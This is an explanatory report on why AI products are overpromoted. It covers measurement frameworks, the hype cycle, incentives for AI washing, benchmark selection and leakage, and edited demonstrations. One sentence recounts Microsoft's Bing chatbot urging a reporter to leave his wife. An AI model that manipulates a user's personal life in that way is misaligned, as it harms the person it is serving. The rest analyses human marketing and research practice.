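# Why AI products are promoted beyond what they deliver, and how manufactured hype differs from mismanaged expectations

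## What counts as hype, and how to measure it

Hype is promotion that claims more for a product than the evidence available at the time supports. Cox Media Group, an American media company, sold advertisers an "AI listening" service that consisted of resold email lists. Apple advertised new Siri features long before they worked. In both cases, customers got less than the advertising had led them to expect, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do little about the other.

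The Cox service is an example of manufactured hype, in which promoters know, or do not care, that the product lacks the ability they claim for it. Siri is an example of the milder category, mismanaged expectations, which arise when developers of a real product promise too much or too early, or fail to correct mistaken expectations. A company with a real product can also manufacture hype. If a firm has a decent transcription tool but knowingly invents a medical use for it, its claims about that use are manufactured hype.

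AI washing means overstating how much artificial intelligence a product contains or what that AI can do. The term doesn't specify whether the seller knew the claim was overstated, so it covers both manufactured hype and mismanaged expectations. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna say they would not be surprised if some "AI" on the market were a fancy wrapper around spreadsheets.

Other writers define hype differently. Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist, stress the pressure on the buyer. In their account, hype inflates something that people are told they must buy or invest in early or miss out. Coyne (2026), in the University of Michigan policy brief *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, identifies hype by the gap between speculated and actual capabilities. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts any claim about performance or capability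 as AI hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. She requires that the research behind a claim be reproducible, that the result hold outside the original experiment, and that the wording match what the researchers measured. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test should not be described as "language understanding".

The definition used here is closest to Thais's, with a date added. Under this definition, a seller who guesses has hyped the product even if the guess happens to be right. Reporting the result of careful tests accurately is not hype, even if the product later fails for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Vague praise, such as "The assistant you've always wanted", is a separate case because it contains no figure to check. Lawyers call it puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on.

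### A four-part gap

"The product fell short" can describe several different failures. It helps to separate four quantities: expected performance *E* (what the audience believes), claimed performance *C* (what the seller says), tested performance *T* (what the seller's own test showed) and delivered performance *D* (what users get). Then

*E* − *D* = (*E* − *C*) + (*C* − *T*) + (*T* − *D*).

This is an accounting device made for this report, not a standard measure from research on hype. It holds for any numbers because *C* and *T* cancel, so it doesn't provide an explanation by itself, but it is useful for deciding where to look.

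Take an invented firm whose software answers customers' emails. Buyers expect it to settle 95% of emails without human help. The advertisement says 90%. The firm's own trial, on a tidy set of old emails, gave 80%, and in the buyers' offices the software settles 55%. The total gap is 40 percentage points, and it splits into 5 + 10 + 25:

- *E* − *C*, 5 points, is belief that ran ahead of the seller's words. Buyers may have picked it up from the press, from films or from the word "AI". The seller is not always innocent of it, since a staged video can plant a belief that no sentence in the advertisement states.
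- *C* − *T*, 10 points, is overstatement. The firm had one result and advertised a better one.
- *T* − *D*, 25 points, is the error of a test that did not resemble real use. Thais gives a medical example: a tool for predicting disease from images may work in the hospital whose images trained it and fail in the next one.

Suppose the same firm had advertised 75% and buyers had still expected 95%. The terms become 20, −5 and 25. The advertisement now understates the firm's own result, but buyers are just as disappointed as before. A large total gap is therefore poor evidence that an advertisement was dishonest.

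A small *C* − *T* does not prove that a seller is honest either, because the seller can tamper with the test. Thais recounts that Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, to support exaggerated performance claims in its marketing. A company that does this can quote its score accurately, so the error appears in *T* − *D* instead of *C* − *T*. Only users will then catch it, because someone reading the test report would see a claim that matches the score.

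When a seller has never run a test, *T* is missing and the last two terms merge into *C* − *D*. That absence is worth reporting, because it means the seller has no substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold for a factual claim when making it. The arithmetic also works only if all four figures refer to the same task, on the same scale, at the same time. Many real cases will not supply four such figures, and for those the letters serve better as a checklist than as a sum. The terms also don't measure intent. A ten-point overstatement could come from a lie or from a marketing department using last month's forecast.

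### Why the date matters

AI improves fast enough that a false claim can become true within months. If the invented firm switches to a better model eight months after launch and the software then settles 90% of emails, the advertisement becomes accurate. It was still hype when it ran, and customers who bought in the first month had paid for software that settled 90% of emails but received software that settled 55%.

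Self-driving cars show the same thing over a longer period. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2017 that the vision could be realised "right now". Thais quotes both men and describes autonomous driving as perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology. Driverless taxis have since entered commercial service in several cities, but that does not make Huang's claim accurate when he made it.

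Critics' claims also apply only to the products their evidence covers. Thais reported in 2024 that image generators could not correctly follow prompts about the position or number of objects. Her evidence came from studies published in 2022 and 2023, so anyone who repeats the claim about a current model without a new test is making an unsupported claim. Her statement that safe and reliable autonomous vehicles were still out of reach in the near term relied on a 2019 source. *Beyond the AI hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, acknowledges that some sceptical concerns are well founded but warns that others may underestimate current progress. People can avoid these mistakes by recording which version of the product a claim concerned, the date, and what evidence existed then.

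### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations rise and fall comes from Gartner, an American firm that sells technology advice to companies. Gartner introduced its "hype cycle" in 1995 and draws new charts every year, placing each technology at a point on a single curve with five stages:

1. At the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, use is growing but there is still more hype than proof.
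3. In the trough of disillusionment, early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
4. On the slope of enlightenment, adopters see some benefits and others learn how to adapt the technology to their own organisations.
5. On the plateau of productivity, the technology goes mainstream.

The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to the innovation's proven value over time. Gartner estimates that an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle and concedes that some "fall off along the way". The charts, based on a curve devised by the analyst Jackie Fenn, are meant to help companies decide when to adopt an innovation. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, offered them to clients as a "scorecard to separate hype from reality".

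A technology's position on the curve is hard to determine. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*, Gartner judged in June 2024 that generative AI, which produces text and images, had passed the peak, and wrote that AI investment focused on it "in most cases, has yet to deliver its anticipated business value". A year and a half later, Coyne put machine-learning advances in AI near the peak. The two placements are not strictly comparable, since generative AI is only one part of machine learning, but a chart whose readings depend so much on how one defines the category is an imprecise measure. Gartner's placements also shift. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that the firm moved cloud AI services, meaning AI tools that companies rent over the internet, from the slope of enlightenment back into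 the trough, even though the curve only runs forward.

The evidence is against the Gartner hype cycle as a general description of how technologies develop. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist traced breakthrough technologies using decades of Gartner's placements and its own additional data. Only a small share, perhaps a fifth, went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many technologies spread without the boom and bust, and of the technologies that fell into the trough, an estimated six in ten never recovered. The analysis extended 2016 work by the investor Michael Mullany. His firm, Icon Ventures, wrote in its summary, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well."

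Academic reviewers reached compatible results. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found mismatches with the model. They suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary technology life cycle models, without assuming that the full sequence will appear. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot".

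Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, raise a more basic problem. Users of the model are inconsistent about what its vertical axis measures. Sometimes it is expectation and sometimes visibility, which researchers measure by counting patents, press coverage or web searches. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a scandal makes a product highly visible while expectations of it collapse. Shi and Herniman also find no theory in the earlier literature that explains why hype rises and falls, or how the end of the hype curve connects to the ordinary S-shaped curve of adoption.

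Waves of enthusiasm and disappointment do occur in some fields. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies it covered. But not every technology follows the cycle, and The Economist estimates that one in the trough is more likely to stay there than to climb out. The promised recovery is also the part of the cycle that a struggling vendor has most reason to quote.

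The curve is also of limited use for judging a particular product, even where it fits. It tracks something like *E* for a whole technology and doesn't show what one seller claimed, what that seller's test found or what the buyers received. Gartner's written commentary can be more useful than the line. Gartner (2026) observes that concern about generative AI has shifted from what the models can do to whether applications work reliably and repay their cost, which is a complaint about *D*.

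### Studying hype without presuming it false

Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examine the effects of promises, whether or not they come true. Their starting point is that a new technology has few performance figures in its early years, so investors and engineers decide largely on what they expect it to become. As Shi and Herniman summarise the argument, a widely shared expectation gives laboratories, firms and funders a common point of reference, which lets them coordinate before there are many results. The money and staff that follow may help the forecast come true, but bad results or trouble in the financial markets can make the expectation collapse.

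Pollock and Williams, in *Hype not noise*, build on this tradition and call for a new research agenda, "hype studies". They describe the dotcom boom of the late 1990s as hype "in the wild" and say hype has since become "structured, calculable, and governable". Analysts rank vendors, vendors hire specialists to brief the analysts, and buyers plan around the rankings. On this view, Gartner's chart describes the trade in expectations and is also a product in it.

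Hype studies takes a symmetrical approach, borrowed from the sociology of science, where it means explaining true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Researchers trace who made a promise, who vouched for it and who acted on it, without first deciding whether it was a lie or a vision. The strongest reason for this approach is that it avoids hindsight bias. Companies must often choose before good evidence exists, so a historian who sorts their choices into foolish and wise by outcome will misdescribe how they chose.

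Bender and Hanna reject this kind of neutrality. They argue that AI as currently promoted is a con that enriches a few well-placed firms while replacing good services with poor imitations. They acknowledge useful applications, such as spell-checkers and image-processing tools that help radiologists decide which parts of a scan need the most scrutiny, but think the marketing obscures them. They also note that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but say that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way."

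The two camps disagree less than it appears, because they are mostly discussing different kinds of claim. "This technology will transform banking" is a forecast, which nobody can judge true or false when it is made, so the symmetrical approach is useful here. "This service listens to conversations" describes a product on sale, and a buyer needs to know whether it is true. A sociologist may still want to explain why people believed it, but suspending judgement on its truth would not help anyone who has paid. Much AI marketing slides from forecasts into statements about existing products, and Coyne observes that many companies' claims about current products are really claims about future ones.

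Bender and Hanna dismiss the seller's state of mind too quickly. They are right that it matters little for counting the harm, since a buyer loses the same money whether or not the seller believed the claim. But it matters a good deal for preventing further cases. A better internal test might stop a developer who sincerely misjudged the product, but it will not stop someone who knows the claim is false.

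## Why exaggerated claims are rewarded

The buyer of an AI tool usually knows less about it than the seller does, which economists call an information asymmetry. A hospital can't measure how well a diagnostic program works on its own patients until it has bought and installed the program, whereas the developer has at least seen some test results.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show what happens to a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale. Buyers then offer even less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

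The same can happen with software. Suppose half the tools for answering customers' emails resolve 80% of them and are worth $8,000 a year to a buyer, while the other half resolve 40% and are worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay about $6,000. If the better tool costs $7,000 a year to run, its maker has to stop selling it, even though an informed buyer would have paid up to $8,000.

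Akerlof's argument doesn't require anyone to lie, but the maker of the weaker tool can falsely advertise 80% too, at no extra cost. Buyers who have seen this before may start subtracting ten points from every figure they read. They then take a truthful 80% to mean 70%, so the seller of a tool that really achieves 80% has to claim 90% to get credit for it.

Free trials and money-back guarantees weaken the effect, so it matters less for a chatbot that anyone can try in five minutes than for a system that takes a year to install. But trials often miss rare failures. If a tool makes a serious mistake once in 500 cases, a trial of 100 cases has about an 80% chance of showing no such mistake.

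### Money arrives before results

Investors also have to judge claims they can't yet check. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes venture capital as a business that backs companies with no immediate profits and technologies that don't yet exist. At that stage, investors have only the founder's account of how the technology will perform.

How a startup is pitched affects whether it gets funded. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma used machine learning to score the faces, voices and wording in full videos of startup pitches. Passionate, warm pitches were more likely to win funding, but among the funded startups, those with more positive pitches went on to perform worse. A natural reading is that warmth helped some weaker businesses get funded. The study covers startup pitches in general, so it doesn't show that AI founders are any worse than others.

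Managers of listed companies can profit from today's share price even if the promised product never appears. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) tested whether this incentive changes what they say. It measured "AI talk" by counting AI-related terms in the prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls, but only in passages about AI work the firm was currently doing in-house. "AI walk" was the share of a firm's positions whose descriptions in employees' résumés mention AI. The main sample covers 721 American firms outside the technology industry between 2016 and mid-2024.

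Li then compared firms whose chief executives' wealth depended heavily on the share price with firms where it depended little. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI talk rose by roughly 0.9 standard deviations more in the first group, while the extra rise in AI staffing was less than a tenth of that. The two groups had moved in parallel before the launch, which makes it more plausible that the pay incentive caused the difference.

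Competition adds to the pressure to exaggerate. A buyer who shortlists three suppliers from twenty will probably start with the advertised figures, so a firm that honestly reports 80% when its rivals claim 90% may never get a meeting to show that its product works. *Caught up in the AI rat race* measures AI washing by comparing a firm's rank among its peers for disclosed AI investment with its rank for actual AI investment. Pressure from technological rivals increased washing, particularly among firms with more to gain from the capital market. The paper also considers "AI hushing", in which firms understate their AI investment to avoid tipping off competitors, so exaggeration is not always the profitable choice.

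*Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) reports that the market penalised companies that said nothing or only vague things about AI, while companies that made specific, actionable disclosures early gained an advantage. This gives companies with nothing concrete to report a reason to invent specifics, since investors often can't check a claim on the day it is made.

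### What the AI label is worth

On 15 April 2026 Allbirds, a wool sneaker maker days from closing down, announced that it would become an AI computing company, though it had no history in that business (Wahba, *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, 2026). Its shares ended the day up 582% (Bloomberg Law, *Allbirds Pivots to AI From Sneakers and Shareholders Love It*, 2026). They lost most of that gain within weeks. In June, *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company still had no infrastructure or customers, and that its new name and new chief executive had sent the shares up more than 50% in a morning before they fell back.

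The size of the April jump overstates how many people believed in the plan. Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching* notes that short sellers, who bet on a falling price, held almost a fifth of the stock. When a price rises sharply, they have to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes it higher still. The jump also did not require a false statement, because shareholders can exaggerate a plan that the company announced accurately. In the four-part gap, this is *E* exceeding *C*.

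Li's evidence is less dramatic but covers far more firms. In the three days around an earnings announcement, share returns were higher for firms that talked more about AI, but not for firms with more AI staff. Over 270 and 360 days, investors valued AI talk less from firms that had no AI staff in the following year than from firms that did. Li controls for earnings surprises, but managers may bring up AI on the same call as other good news, so the short-run figure could overstate the effect of the talk itself. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) found a similar sequence among Chinese companies, with heavy AI washers earning abnormally high returns three to six months after disclosure, followed by a reversal.

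The evidence for startups is harder to interpret. Carta's *State of Private Markets* review of 2025, which covers companies that use Carta's software to manage their shares, found that the median valuation of AI startups was 38% higher than that of other startups at Series A, usually the first large round of venture funding, and 193% higher from Series E onward. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reported that AI companies raised more than 60% of the venture capital on its platform in the first quarter of 2026. Developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products run on) had a median Series A valuation of about $300 million, compared with $55 million for startups outside AI.

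These figures compare different businesses. A company building foundation models may deserve a higher price than one selling accounting software, and medians can't show how much of the difference comes from the AI label. *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (Sudarmaji, 2026) found no premium among 2,850 startups, but that result is weak too. The study used a public dataset from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and identified AI startups by keyword search. It also controlled for headcount, its strongest predictor of funding. Startups that raise more money hire more people, so this control could hide a premium.

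The cleanest test would show investors the same pitch with and without an AI label. Santa Clara University's *The Future of the Pitch* ran a similar test for crowdfunding by placing advertisements on Reddit and counting clicks. Marking a product as AI-assisted reduced interest, even when people had made it entirely by hand. The drop was larger for art than for software, and it disappeared or reversed among people who knew the product area well. "AI-assisted" describes how a product was made, not whether it runs on AI, but the result suggests that an AI label doesn't help sell every product to every audience. There is much stronger evidence that the label pays in stock markets, mainly for the first few months.

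### How selection produces hype without a lie

Suppose twenty firms sell tools that are each truly 80% accurate. Each firm tests its tool once, on its own 100 randomly chosen cases, and publishes the score honestly. The standard error, which measures how far such scores typically stray from the truth by luck, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Suppose twenty AI tools are each correct 80% of the time, and each is tested on 100 cases. By chance, some will score 76% and others 84%. The best score will be about 87.5% on average, and the tool that gets it will appear in the headline, the investor presentation and the buyer's shortlist. That tool is no better than the other nineteen, and if somebody tests it again on 100 new cases, its expected score is 80%.

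The general formula is

expected best score = *μ* + *σ* × *m*ₙ,

where *μ* is the true accuracy, *σ* is the standard error and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). For twenty draws *m*ₙ is about 1.87, so the best score is 80 + 4 × 1.87 ≈ 87.5. The bell curve is an approximation here, and an exact calculation comes out about 0.3 points lower.

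| Tools tested | *m*ₙ | Expected best score, 100 cases each | Expected best score, 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.0% | 83.2% |

Larger tests help a lot. Using the same cases for every tool also helps, because a hard or easy set then lowers or raises all the scores together. If the correlation between any two tools' scores is *ρ*, the luck term shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score falls from 87.5% to about 85.3%.

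Real products differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the tools' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, then adding the 4 points of test noise gives observed scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of twenty will score about 89.3%, but its true accuracy will average about 83.4%. A buyer who picks the top scorer chooses sensibly but gets a tool that is, on average, about six points less accurate than its score.

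In the four-part gap, this error appears entirely in *T* − *D*, as it would with a rigged test, although nobody has cheated here. A reader needs to know how many tools were tested, or see a second test of the winner. The moral position is different when a single firm tests twenty versions of its own tool and publishes only the best score, because the firm knows about the other nineteen results and its customers don't.

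### From the laboratory to the investor

A claim also changes as people pass it on. Suppose a laboratory runs the comparison above on email tools, and the winner scores 87 out of 100. Each person who repeats the result shortens it for a respectable reason, and some of the meaning is lost each time.

| Who passes it on | What they write | What they gain | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | "The best of twenty tools settled 87 of 100 archived emails" | A publication and a case for further funding | Nothing yet |
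| Press office | "AI settles 87% of customer emails" | Coverage | The nineteen other tools, the small test and the fact that the emails were old |
| Journalist | "AI can now handle customer service" | Readers | The error rate, and how well the existing method did |
| Industry analyst | "Autonomous customer service is maturing quickly" | Reports to sell and vendors willing to talk | The particular product |
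| Investor | "This company will replace call centres" | A higher price for a stake already bought | Any sign that this is a forecast |

Researchers sometimes leave a qualification out of a paper's title, before any press office sees the work. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, discuss a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", but they wrote in the title that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Many more people will see the title than the caveat.

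LaCroix and colleagues argue that much AI vocabulary has both a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. "Alignment", for example, suggests harmony with human values, but in practice it often refers to training a model against a particular measure of people's preferences. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using such a word to evoke the broad meaning while keeping the narrow one available as a defence. A company can benefit from the impression that its system reasons and then, if challenged, say that it only meant intermediate text. LaCroix and colleagues call the ambiguity strategic even if nobody intends it, because its effect on a mixed audience is foreseeable.

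The argument works better for some words than for others. "Hallucination", one of the main examples, does imply that a program has perceptions, but it also suggests to customers that the program makes things up, which a promoter is unlikely to want. Still, a technical term can reach the public without its definition even if nobody changes the wording, which makes this kind of exaggeration very hard to police.

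In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT was promoted, using the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent figures (most of them technology executives and investors), and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. In his account, the companies began by presenting language models as sources of knowledge, although the models generated text from statistical patterns and often got facts wrong. He calls this strategic ignorance. OpenAI's page, for example, invited users to "Ask me anything!"

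Elon Musk then called ChatGPT "scary good", and Bill Gates wrote that the age of AI had begun. The *Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. Bareis argues that such uncanny episodes drew as much attention to chatbots as praise did.

The press also added excitement by describing competition between companies as a battle. Bareis found that this language came more from the *Times* than from the chief executives. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that he was sometimes concerned by the word "race". Readers like a contest, and a contest between large companies suggests that the prize is valuable, so a reporter can raise expectations of a product without making any claim about its performance.

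The last part of Bareis's account is less convincing. He treats the open letters of 2023 that warned of catastrophe, including human extinction, as another stage of the hype, because they kept attention on chatbots and off present harms such as misinformation. They may have had that effect, but attracting attention does not make a warning exaggerated, and some signatories, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, were not selling a chatbot. Judging whether the warnings were sound requires evidence about the risk, which a study of rhetoric doesn't provide.

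His method also can't show how much any of this influenced the public. ChatGPT had 100 million users by February 2023, and some of the excitement must have come from using a product that did things they had not seen a computer do.

Journalists can also gain by correcting exaggerated claims. *MIT Technology Review* published a package of articles examining what generative AI could do and how much the promises of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had shaped expectations. The Online News Association's *Hype Correction* entry lists the package as a finalist for a journalism award. But such corrections tend to come after the original claim has influenced people, including investors who have already bought because of it.

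### Promises too distant to check

Customers eventually test most exaggerated claims, but there is no set time for testing promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation in an undefined future, which hold attention and investment because nobody can verify them now.

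Vague promises help a technology's promoters because they appeal to investors with quite different hopes, and the promoters can change the application or the deadline when something goes wrong. A narrow promise, such as a drug that lowers blood sugar by a stated amount, can visibly fail. Venture capital suits vague promises because an early investor can sometimes sell to someone who believes in the technology more, instead of waiting for it to work.

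Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as the largest "sociotechnical fiction" of the present, but the argument doesn't support that claim, because a promise that nobody can check yet may still come true. Investors' continued enthusiasm is poor evidence either way, since the promise is so vague that almost no result would have obliged them to change their minds.

### Is hype useful?

The best defence of hype, which comes from the sociology of expectations, is that a shared forecast can help make itself true by coordinating people. For example, a chipmaker won't design a chip for software that nobody has written, and programmers won't write software for a chip that doesn't exist, unless both believe the same forecast.

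Belief in a claim can help make it true when the obstacle is coordination or a shortage of money, but not when the claim is about what a product already on sale can do. If a program misreads blurred scans today, a hospital's faith in it will not help today's patients, though it may help fund research that benefits later ones.

People can often coordinate on an honest forecast, but sometimes an honest forecast would not raise the money. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it returns $3 million to its investors and produces $7 million of benefits for everyone else, such as published methods and trained engineers. Investors who know the odds expect to get back $600,000, so they stay away. If they are told the chance is 60%, they expect $1.8 million and invest.

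At the true odds, the project is worth $2 million to society, twice its cost. The exaggeration has done some good, but at an average loss of $400,000 to the investors. A public grant could have funded the same project without deceiving anyone. The gain to society also depends on the benefits to others being real. If those benefits were $1 million instead of $7 million, the project would be worth $800,000 on average, less than it cost, and the hype would have destroyed value.

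Li's data allow a partial test of whether talking about AI leads firms to invest in it. Before 2019, firms that talked more about AI went on to employ more AI staff. That link weakened considerably in later years, so a company's promises became a poor guide to its own investment. The test cannot rule out the larger version of the defence, in which shared enthusiasm leads every firm in an industry to hire, because Li's method removes anything that affects a whole industry in a given quarter.

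The limited industry-level evidence is discouraging. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* reports that Chinese industries with more AI washing later produced fewer high-quality patents. The researchers interpret this as AI washing diverting resources from real innovation, but firms in industries with few good ideas may also have more reason to exaggerate.

The people who make an exaggerated promise often don't lose when it fails. Early investors may have sold by then. The losses fall on whoever bought late, on customers who planned around the product, and on honest competitors who couldn't raise money while investors were funding the exaggerated version. Bareis observes that someone always profits from hype, even as it fades, because money only changes hands. This is right about who profits but understates the waste, since engineers who spent three years on a useless product can't get that time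 back.

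## How demonstrations, test scores and the word "AI" raise expectations

A seller can raise expectations without stating anything false. People who watch a system succeed once tend to assume that it usually succeeds, so a genuine recording can mislead them as badly as an invented figure. One success shows only that the system can do the task. Buyers also need to know how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how much human help it needs.

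### How a true demonstration misleads

Suppose a video generator produces a usable clip in 30% of attempts. If its maker runs a prompt ten times, the chance of getting at least one usable clip is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The maker can therefore easily produce a film of five good clips, all of them real, by leaving out the failures. A customer who runs the same five prompts once each has about a 1 in 400 chance (0.3⁵) of getting five usable clips.

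The maker can also choose easy prompts. It may know that the generator does well with one person walking along a beach and badly with six people passing plates round a table, and show only the beach. Viewers can't tell from the film which scenes the system handles badly, or how often it fails if the maker has thrown away the failures.

Editors can also cut the waiting time from a demonstration. In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video that showed it identifying drawings, interpreting gestures and spotting a sleight-of-hand trick. Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* reports that the video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout". The description under the video added, below a "more" button, that Google had reduced the latency (the delay before a response) and shortened Gemini's outputs. A ten-second pause would spoil a conversation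 with an AI system, though it would hardly matter in software that writes reports overnight.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's self-regulatory system, asked whether Google's video accurately showed how well and how fast Gemini answered. BBB National Programs, which runs NAD, reported in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) that Google then agreed to unlist the video, removing it from search results. NAD never ruled on the merits, and the video stayed available beside a blog post explaining how Google had made it.

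Human help is probably the hardest omission to notice in a demonstration. An illustration may look like the result of one prompt when a designer spent an afternoon rewording the prompt, choosing among forty results and retouching the best one. A customer using the tool without a designer's help may get worse results.

In the four-part gap, these techniques mainly widen *E* − *C*, because the company never states a success rate. *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) proposes labelling demonstrations with notes such as "sequence shortened" or "selected from 3 tries". The second label would be especially useful, since a clip chosen from three attempts is much better evidence than one chosen from three hundred.

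### Six patterns in AI advertising

Zhu and colleagues studied 53 promotional videos for 29 generative AI products of interest to designers and other creative workers. The videos appeared between August 2022 and July 2024, mostly on the companies' own YouTube channels. The researchers divided them into 248 segments, coded the words and images in each, and identified six patterns of hype with fifteen sub-categories. The totals below are theirs, and the sub-category figures are sums of the entries in their codebook. One video can appear in several rows.

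| Pattern | Videos | Sub-categories, with the number of videos in each |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Black boxing (16), performance puffery (18), risk obscuration (46), technology enchantment (7) |
| Democratise AI | 23 | Universal accessibility (7), augment human (15), liberate workers (4) |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | Utopian future (16), beta-related hype (3) |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Personification (15) |
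| AI washing | 11 | "ChatGPT" badge (2), biased comparison (3), AI as "snake oil" (6) |
| Fearmongering | 8 | Fear of missing out (2), fear of becoming obsolete (7) |

Beta-related hype means promoting unfinished features as breakthroughs, a "ChatGPT" badge means comparing a product to a famous one, and "snake oil" means presenting AI as the remedy for every task.

Black boxing means showing a product's output while giving little idea of how the product made it. In a video for Stability AI's animation toolkit, viewers see the input beside the finished animation, but not the prompts or the steps in between, so they can't tell whether the result took one attempt or fifty. Adding technical detail doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another video, Stability AI displayed the software's settings but sped up the generation without saying so.

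The count of 50 for "mystify AI" depends heavily on one criterion. A video was counted if it had no compliance notice, such as a copyright or medical disclaimer, and 45 of the 53 had none. Without that criterion, the count falls to 27. Omitting a notice does not necessarily raise expectations of the product, as when an advertisement for a drawing tool lacks a copyright notice.

Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the products, so they can't show which claims were false. They count telling beginners that they can use a tool as "democratise AI", whether or not it's true. A well-presented video can still promise too much. The researchers credit an Apple Intelligence video with a clearly visible notice about availability, but Apple Intelligence's new Siri features weren't ready.

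The stronger evidence is that the advertisers gave people little with which to judge performance. Only nine videos showed the product operating in a realistic setting. The makers stated that the generated material was unmodified, or identified its source, in only four.

### Why test scores overstate use

A test score predicts performance only on cases like those in the test, and only if the system wasn't trained on the test itself. It looks more reliable than a demonstration because it counts failures as well as successes.

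Data leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the system during training. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, some of which may contain a published benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 70% of the others. It will score 75% on the benchmark, but 70% on a buyer's questions if they are all new.

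Leakage can also happen through carelessness. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, simulated researchers who used a whole dataset to choose their model's input measurements before setting some cases aside for testing. Those cases had already influenced the model's design, so they could no longer be used to test how it would perform on new ones.

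A developer can also tune a system to a benchmark without any leak. A team that keeps adjusting its best version and retesting it on the same questions gradually fits the system to the quirks of the test, in addition to benefiting from the selection effect.

These errors can distort a whole field. In published research on detecting brain disorders with machine learning, Saidi and colleagues point out, smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. That is the wrong way round, because more data should improve a properly trained model or leave it unchanged. They represent the accuracy that a team measures as

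*A* + *αn^β* + error,

where *n* is the number of cases and *A* is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited data. The constants *α* and *β* are both negative and describe how the model improves as *n* grows. The error has an average of *ζ*/√*n*, which comes from overfitting to the test, and a standard deviation of *c*/√*n*, which comes from luck. Teams publish only if the measured accuracy passes some threshold.

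One of their simulations uses *A* = 0.78, *α* = −1.24, *β* = −0.76, *ζ* = 0.45 and *c* = 0.5. If teams publish only results above 80%, a threshold chosen here for illustration, those values give:

| Cases | True accuracy | Average measured accuracy | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.7% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 77.3% | 78.8% | 80.9% |

The model built on 50 cases is worse, but it looks better in print.

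Saidi and colleagues then estimated *A* from published results. For telling people with schizophrenia from healthy people by brain scan, they estimated 73% (95% confidence interval 70% to 81%). A later study of 1,100 people reported 80%, which is within that interval. For autism they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a later study of 1,026 people reported only 75%, so even the corrected figure may have been too high. Reusing a test can inflate a chatbot's score in the same way, though these numbers don't carry over to chatbots.

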